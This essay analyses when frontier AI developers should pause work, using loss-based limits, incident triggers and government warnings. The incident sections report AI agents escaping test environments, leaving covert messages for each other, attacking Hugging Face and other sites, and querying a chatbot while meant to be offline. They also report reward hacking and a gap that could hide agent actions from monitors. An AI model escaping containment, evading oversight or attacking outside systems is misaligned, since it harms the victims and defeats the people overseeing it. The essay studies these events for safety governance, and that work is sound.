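This pause condition has a signal and the outline of a resumption rule, but Pachocki has not set the number at which development would stop. OpenAI staff told critics that they were not making a specific proposal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also points out that the essay does not mention any outside checks. Each developer would stop based on its own model's loss, so the signal would come from inside the company. It would come from outside only if a developer also promised to act on a rival's published figure.

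A limit based on loss still has some appeal, because a developer can measure loss before turning the model into a product, and the figure reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for setting limits. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary. But part of Pachocki's argument is that developers may not be testing for the next dangerous ability. If so, they need a limit that doesn't depend on knowing what that ability is.

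### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, from the first Claude model in 2023 to its latest internal ones. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

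As the basis for a limit, though, Kaplan thinks it has three drawbacks. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. To show how much this matters, he set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures:

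| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A model with a low loss is therefore at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss is not necessarily weak.

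Kaplan could score OpenAI's models himself because they were on sale. He had their losses only because Pachocki had published them.

All of these models came out in 2024 or early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and has little held-out data, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Loss may therefore be a better measure of progress in 2026 than it was in 2024. A limit on loss alone would still be inadequate, because the earlier period shows that a company can make a lot of progress while its loss barely changes.

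Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how fast capability rises at a given loss in open models, whose loss anyone can calculate. Among those that reason before answering, it rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially under a cap, when companies would put all their effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

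The second drawback Kaplan sees is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised much the same objection in a November comment on Davidmanheim's post, and Davidmanheim had replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He has some evidence for this from his own company, Anthropic. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

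Companies could also use a pause to find better training methods, then advance quickly once it ended. Stein-Perlman raised this problem in the same comment and argued for caps on computing power or delays before deployment instead of limits on how capable a model may be.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the labs to check the figures. He links the measures to a proposal by Dario Amodei that labs wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. These measures would catch a model like o3, but only after most of its training. Loss can give an earlier warning, so there seems to be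 good reason to use both.

### Why the labs' figures are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Some code is much easier to predict than other code. For example, a programmer may repeat a standard opening in hundreds of files. Two equally good models could therefore get quite different losses if one company's code was more repetitive.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss on that word is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 per token, although its prediction of the word (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) is no better. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to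 any fixed limit.

The difference in tokens is fairly easy to correct, by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The difference in text is harder to correct, because companies would have to test their models on the same held-out material. If they all had a copy, it could end up in someone's training data. If one company kept the material to itself, the others would have to let it test their unreleased models.

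Kaplan notes that until someone solves this, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. A sudden steepening would show that a rival was improving faster than before, but not which company was ahead or whether either had reached a common limit.

### What other measures would reveal

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed that companies report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the first. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each kind of task, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than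 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

By Anthropic's count, its live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions made in August. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed problems. The share of computing power used for safety research is also hard to interpret. A small share doesn't prove neglect, because safety research often needs much less computing power than training does.

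Companies may hesitate to publish such figures because rivals would read them too. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The other measures would probably reveal different information.

| Measure | Why it matters for a pause | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Early evidence that stronger models are coming | Whether the company's pretraining methods have improved |
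| Capability after training | Closer to what the model can actually do | How strong the next release may be |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Whether the company could catch a misbehaving model | Little about how to build a better one |
| Share of research led by AI | How near AI is to building its own successors | Which kinds of research it can take over, if the company publishes the details |
| Oversight of agents | Whether people can still see and stop what agents do | Little, beyond how widely the company uses agents |
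| Division of computing power | Whether the company is putting more into stronger models | Its priorities, and perhaps the timing of a large training run |

How much a rival learns depends on what a developer discloses. Anthropic published the 26% but was more guarded about how much AI had sped up its research. It gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

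METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator with similar access could report only whether a model had passed an agreed limit, which is all a rival would need to apply its pause condition. But the evaluator might not reach a clear yes or no. In METR's case, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it.

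## When should an incident in the world stop work?

A developer that cannot tell how capable a rival's model is may still hear when that model breaks into someone's servers. In 2026, incidents twice led OpenAI to stop training its most advanced models. Both times, its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had got out of their test environments. These cases show how one company decided what to stop and when to start again, but because the agents were OpenAI's own, they don't show how a developer reacts to an incident elsewhere.

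### The Hugging Face attack and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to their test. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

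OpenAI saw early signs of trouble, but Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp how much that mattered. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, on 19 July, and led its staff to connect the two events the next day.

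OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It is less frank in the full technical report, which says that they "could have", as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out.

The company immediately halted research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it locked away the weights of the model most responsible. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

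OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to late July. OpenAI said it used the time to attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring, but it did not publish a test that it had to pass before restarting. It did outline a condition for the largest run. Smaller training runs and evaluations had to show that the safeguards worked and provide "more evidence of alignment", though OpenAI would decide how much more was enough.

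### The Astra slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced a separate slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that after internal evaluations the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities. The company said it would slow Astra's development and pause any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

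OpenAI was applying its Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models, so this was an ordinary pause condition based on its own tests. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI explained the two stops in the same announcement, so they are easy to confuse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But if Kahn's date is right, the two-week training pause began before the Astra finding. A written rule covered Astra, whereas OpenAI seems to have had no published rule about what to stop after an attack like the one in July.

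### The second escape

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline sent queries to a public chatbot during a test of its ability to search for information. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had again paused training of its most advanced models. The company also stopped running its most capable models entirely, which made this pause broader in one respect than the earlier one.

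The resumption rule was clearer too. According to Kahn, OpenAI would restart once it had confirmed it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and had done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system). Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training.

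The public heard about the restart only on 23 October, three weeks late. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The September pause had a definite test for restarting, but no outsider is known to have checked that OpenAI passed it.

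It is harder to tell who noticed the September escape first. OpenAI published the first account of the chatbot episode. But earlier that week, the independent research firm Transluce had said an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about the claim when Kahn wrote, and the two events may or may not be connected.

Outsiders found other incidents first. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) says that Transluce's researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that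 it had not made the episode public. A pause condition that counted only the incidents a developer announces would have missed these, at least for a while.

| | After Hugging Face | Astra | After 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Attack by its own agents | Its own evaluations | Escape by its own agent |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face disclosed the attack first | OpenAI | OpenAI published first; Transluce had reported a possibly related event |
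| What stopped | Risky jobs, some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run | Astra work below the new security standard | Training and use of the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; over a month for the largest run | Varied by job | Up to 11 days |
| Test for restarting | None published for the two-week pause; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Stricter security | Gap closed and more red-teaming done |

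### Did any other developer stop?

Anthropic did stop work, though mainly over its own incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems without authorisation during tests. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

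Anthropic then paused outside testing of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its internal testing too. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, after the company built a classifier to detect and block attempts to escape. Some environments remained paused until staff could check them by hand.

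In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own training pause may well have been under way at the time, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August.

By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers known to have paused training over the attacks, although Meta had also disclosed an autonomous hack. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

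The order of events at Anthropic seems more useful than the pause itself. A rival's incident led the company to search its own records, where it found similar trouble, and it then stopped some work. An outside incident can be valuable without halting work by itself, because it can prompt a developer to search its own records and decide whether to pause based on what it finds.

### One's own model, a rival's model and a near miss

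When a developer's own model causes harm, there is little doubt that the danger exists in the developer's systems, but the developer still has to determine how widely. OpenAI had reason to stop more than one experiment because it trained and tested other models on the same infrastructure.

When a rival's model causes harm, a developer knows less about the cause than it would if its own model were responsible, and its own model may not have the same problem. Self-driving cars offer a well-documented precedent. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber suspended its road tests. Two days after the crash, Toyota paused tests of its own automated cars on US public roads, saying it was concerned that the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. It declined to speculate about the cause.

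Nvidia suspended its tests on public roads a week after Toyota did, but kept its manually driven cars on the road to collect data. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that the crash had given engineers new information and that good engineers would wait to see what they could learn from it. He also pointed out that Uber did not use Nvidia's self-driving platform, although it did use Nvidia chips. Waymo carried on testing, and its chief executive said he was confident that its cars would have coped with a similar situation.

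Neither Toyota nor Nvidia set out in advance what it would have to learn before restarting, so it is hard to judge whether they later returned to public roads because they had learned something or because enough time had passed. Uber, which had more to prove, returned to the streets of Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two employees in each car, driving at low speeds and with automatic emergency braking turned on.

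So companies can stop over a rival's accident without proof that they share its cause. Stopping was probably easier for Toyota and Nvidia than it would be for a frontier developer, because road tests were a small part of what they did, while training is a frontier developer's main business.

A near miss is an event in which something goes wrong but causes little or no harm. Developers already act on some of their own near misses. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. OpenAI paused internal use of a model because of failures its tests had missed, then built new evaluations and monitoring before restoring limited access. A rival's near misses are harder to act on because outsiders rarely hear of them.

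### How severe, and with what response?

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If every such event had required a rival to stop training for two weeks, the rival might have had no time left to train. A pause condition based on incidents therefore needs a severity scale. The scale below is a hypothetical example.

| Severity | Example | If the model is the developer's own | If the model is a rival's |
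|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent gets past one barrier and another stops it | Stop that test until staff fix the fault | Look for the same fault |
| Limited incident | An agent reaches outside systems but does no lasting damage | Stop similar tests and training | Stop similar work unless a check within 14 days rules out a shared cause |
| Serious incident | Agents take control of another company's servers | Stop training and internal use of comparable models | Stop similar work at once, until a check rules out a shared cause |

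On this scale the Hugging Face attack was serious and the September escape was limited, yet OpenAI's response to the September escape was in some ways broader. That is defensible because this second escape came a month after the company had announced new security measures, so it was evidence that those measures were inadequate. A good scale would move a repeated incident up a level even if the harm was small.

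### Do the developer's own systems share the cause?

Whether an incident should stop work can depend on how narrowly the developer defines its cause. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that, of the summer's reported incidents, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping a closed test. In the others, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. If the cause of OpenAI's incident was a model breaking through a barrier, Anthropic did not share that cause.

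If the weakness is defined more broadly as poor monitoring of evaluations, Anthropic shared it with OpenAI. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but was not running them on the evaluations that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some risky tests live, but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Another developer could have asked whether it had the same gap without knowing anything about the flaws OpenAI's agents exploited.

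Both companies also suspect that their training contributed. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they set it.

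Anthropic tested the link with training more directly. It trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. It then ran the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

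That is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's ordinary models are safe, because some of them had gained unauthorised access to real systems in the incidents Anthropic was investigating. Still, it shows that a developer can design and run an experiment on its own models within weeks, based on a rival's incident, and a pause condition could require such an experiment.

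### A deadline and a default

The check also needs a deadline, or a developer could keep training for as long as it investigated. Setting one is hard because the facts come slowly. OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack 36 days after disclosing its role. US crash investigators took 67 days to publish their preliminary report on the Uber accident, which revealed that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

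One solution is to set two deadlines. The developer would check for shared causes within, say, two weeks, using whatever it knew, and check again within two weeks of a full report. After a serious incident, it would keep similar work stopped until it finished the first check.

It also matters what happens if the evidence is inconclusive when the time runs out. OpenAI has a rule for this on a much smaller scale. When its monitors raise their most severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A rule for rivals' incidents could work the same way, but allow weeks instead of minutes. The developer would have to pause unless it could show that it did not share the cause. This could lead to expensive pauses when a rival is secretive, but it would avoid the weak default in Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments.

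### What the law requires

The three main laws and codes on frontier models mostly require the developer to report an incident to a public authority, and none requires an automatic pause.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to such incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on this.

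The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers agents that got around controls during a hacking test.

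New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its approach is close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

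The European code is also the only one of the three in which an incident with someone else's model can create a duty. Signatories must update their risk report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model". Signatories have also agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

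| | In force on 5 December 2026? | Deadline for a first report | Duty after an incident with a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, due on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reassess if the incident undermines the case for safety |

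The European rule comes close to a pause condition with an outside signal, because a rival's accident can require a reassessment, and the reassessment can stop work. But the rule sets no fixed deadline for the update, which signatories need only complete within a reasonable time, and no default if the result is unclear. The developer also makes the judgment itself. The rule may not cover internal models, such as the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

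Developers can reassess only if they hear what happened. California's office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, which is far too slow for a rival that needs to check its own systems within weeks. Developers would learn more if they had to share the technical causes with each other quickly, perhaps through the authority that receives the report. Reporting rules also have to deal with companies that conceal or provoke incidents.

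### Too late for the worst risks?

The main objection to waiting for incidents is that the first one may be the catastrophe. The usual reply is that big accidents have the same causes as smaller ones, and that the smaller ones happen first, which gives developers time to act.

The events at OpenAI partly support the reply. The attack on Hugging Face followed about six weeks of less serious incidents. Agents gained unintended internet access in late May, took over an internal service in late June and caused an outage there on 4 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems a week later. Applying a firm rule about near misses in May might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI now calls the attack a "warning shot" for the whole world, and it did serve as a warning to Anthropic.

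But a warning helps only if the developer finds the fault that matters. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its systems after July, and an agent still got out in September through a gap the company had missed. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

The reply is much weaker for some other dangers. Agents that attack websites leave traces that victims and researchers can find, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack may leave none outside the developer's records until people fall ill. The closest thing to a near miss would be a user who gets dangerous instructions despite the filters and does nothing with them, and only the developer is likely to see that. A model that is good at hiding its behaviour would also cause fewer visible incidents, at least until it no longer needed to hide.

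Incidents are therefore a reasonable trigger for pauses over the risk that agents escape or hack, where small failures seem to be common and to share causes with large ones. For biological weapons and deceptive models, a developer needs earlier triggers, such as test results. In both cases, a year without known incidents is not a good reason to skip a pause that is otherwise required, because incidents can go unnoticed when nobody looks for them.

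## What weight should a government warning carry?

Developers must now report some incidents to governments, so officials may hear of a danger before rival companies do. Officials can advise a developer privately, for instance by telling it that government testers got past one of its filters, or they can issue a public warning. They can also ask a company to hold a model back, a request the company can refuse, or issue a binding order.

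A company has to obey an order whatever its safety framework says, so a pause condition matters only for the other three categories. Without such a condition, a developer can acknowledge the officials' advice and continue its work. The categories are less distinct in practice, because a company may agree to a request mainly to avoid an order.

### What governments know

Intelligence services watch foreign hackers, and much of what they learn never reaches a company's security team. They may know that someone is trying to steal a model or has found a way to misuse it. Nolan (2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

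Governments can also test several developers' models in the same way. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had had such agreements since 2024. A tester with that access can compare unreleased models, which rivals cannot do. The tester could tell one developer that its safeguards were much weaker than the others' without revealing whose were best.

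### Which bodies could issue a warning

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It cannot order a developer to stop. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out its responsibilities, which include managing the voluntary agreements.

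The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to block one. The EU AI Office has more power because it is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to make a developer reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act calls these demands requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

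| Body | Access to models | Power to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | By agreement | None of its own; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | By agreement | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand it | Can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |

Even the European power does not clearly extend to a training run in California. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained when a system could start again.

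The American body is also becoming less likely to issue public warnings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told the body to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the body's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. A pause condition that depended on the body's published findings might therefore never take effect, however worrying the test results were. The condition would have to cover private advice as well.

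### Italy and ChatGPT

An early order against a leading AI developer was about privacy. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' personal data. It cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details ten days earlier, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

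In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, and ask users their age. It restored the service on 28 April but still had to produce a plan for stricter age checks. The conditions were a fairly clear rule for resuming service, although the authority wrote them only after the stop had begun. The order kept the service out of one national market for four weeks and did not require OpenAI to pause training.

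### Two American interventions in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra filters against dangerous uses. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected. Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the filters.

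The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. That evening the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the government would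 never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway. These views are compatible because a company can't judge secret evidence in 90 minutes, and a few days without one model is a small loss if the officials turn out to be right. If Anthropic had already promised to withdraw a model for, say, 72 hours at the request of national security officials, it could have complied without conceding anything about the evidence. It might also have avoided a longer ban.

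Fable returned worldwide only on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. Anthropic also agreed to give federal authorities early access to future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

OpenAI, by contrast, agreed in late June when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI said it did not want to release models this way in the long term. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

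A source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official denied that any such permission was "required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. On that account, nobody in government had decided that the model was safe enough. A pause condition should therefore count only written requests that name the official responsible and state what would satisfy the request. Otherwise, a developer may be unable to show that it received a request or that the request has ended.

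Washington's public response to OpenAI's agent incidents was milder. On 3 August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An executive order in June had already called for voluntary testing, so the framework was not simply a reaction to the attack. OpenAI seems to have paused its training on its own initiative.

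The government forced a model off the market over a disputed jailbreak with no known victims, but answered a real attack by hundreds of agents with voluntary tests. The law may partly explain the difference. Export controls let officials restrict who used a model, but they are poorly suited to an experiment that goes wrong inside an American company. Even so, a developer should not assume that the strength of an official response matches the size of the danger.

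### The vaccine pause of April 2021

A government warning can work without legal force. On 13 April 2021, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million recipients. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

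That was about one case per 1.1 million doses, far too few for an ordinary clinic to notice a pattern, but the agencies could see it because they collected reports from the whole country. They published the numbers along with the recommendation, and states and pharmacies stopped giving the vaccine almost at once. The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

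The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. The count had risen to 15 cases in about 8 million doses, but they now had a better estimate of the risk and judged that the benefits outweighed it. They added a warning about clots to the vaccine's information sheets. A little over a year after the pause, when other vaccines were plentiful, the Food and Drug Administration restricted this one mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

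A frontier developer could follow the example of the April 2021 pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations by keeping its own pause short, publishing its reasons and using the time to learn something specific. But pausing would be more expensive for the developer, because its newest model may bring in much of its revenue. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given, and Americans could get two others.

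### When governments disagree

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March, pointing out that both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The UK and the EU followed on 12 March. That day the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, said it had found no basis for grounding the model. It grounded the model on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a link between the accidents.

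The regulators differed mainly in how much proof they wanted. Two similar crashes were enough for China, while the American regulator waited for evidence of a shared cause. After the first crash, its own analysts had already estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the plane. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public did not learn of the estimate until December 2019.

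In March 2019, China's aviation regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and it was right to do so. An airline that waited for the regulator in the United States, Boeing's home country, would have kept flying the plane for two more days. An AI developer also has to decide which governments' warnings to act on, and an American developer is unlikely to let a Chinese agency pause its work, despite that example. As a workable compromise, the developer could name several agencies in advance and let any one of them start a short pause, but require a second agency's support to extend it.

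A developer that pauses because of a government warning should not need every agency's consent to restart. The United States cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 and the EU did so in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. If every country's regulator had needed to agree, one country could have kept the plane out of service everywhere for two more years.

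### How much should a developer defer?

Secret evidence is the hardest problem. A government may have good reason not to reveal how it learned of a threat, but the developer then cannot tell a real emergency from a mistake or a political quarrel. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes for the loss of Anthropic's models and reported administration officials' complaints that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order. A developer could give a secret request a little weight automatically and more only after someone, perhaps an outside expert with a security clearance, has checked the evidence.

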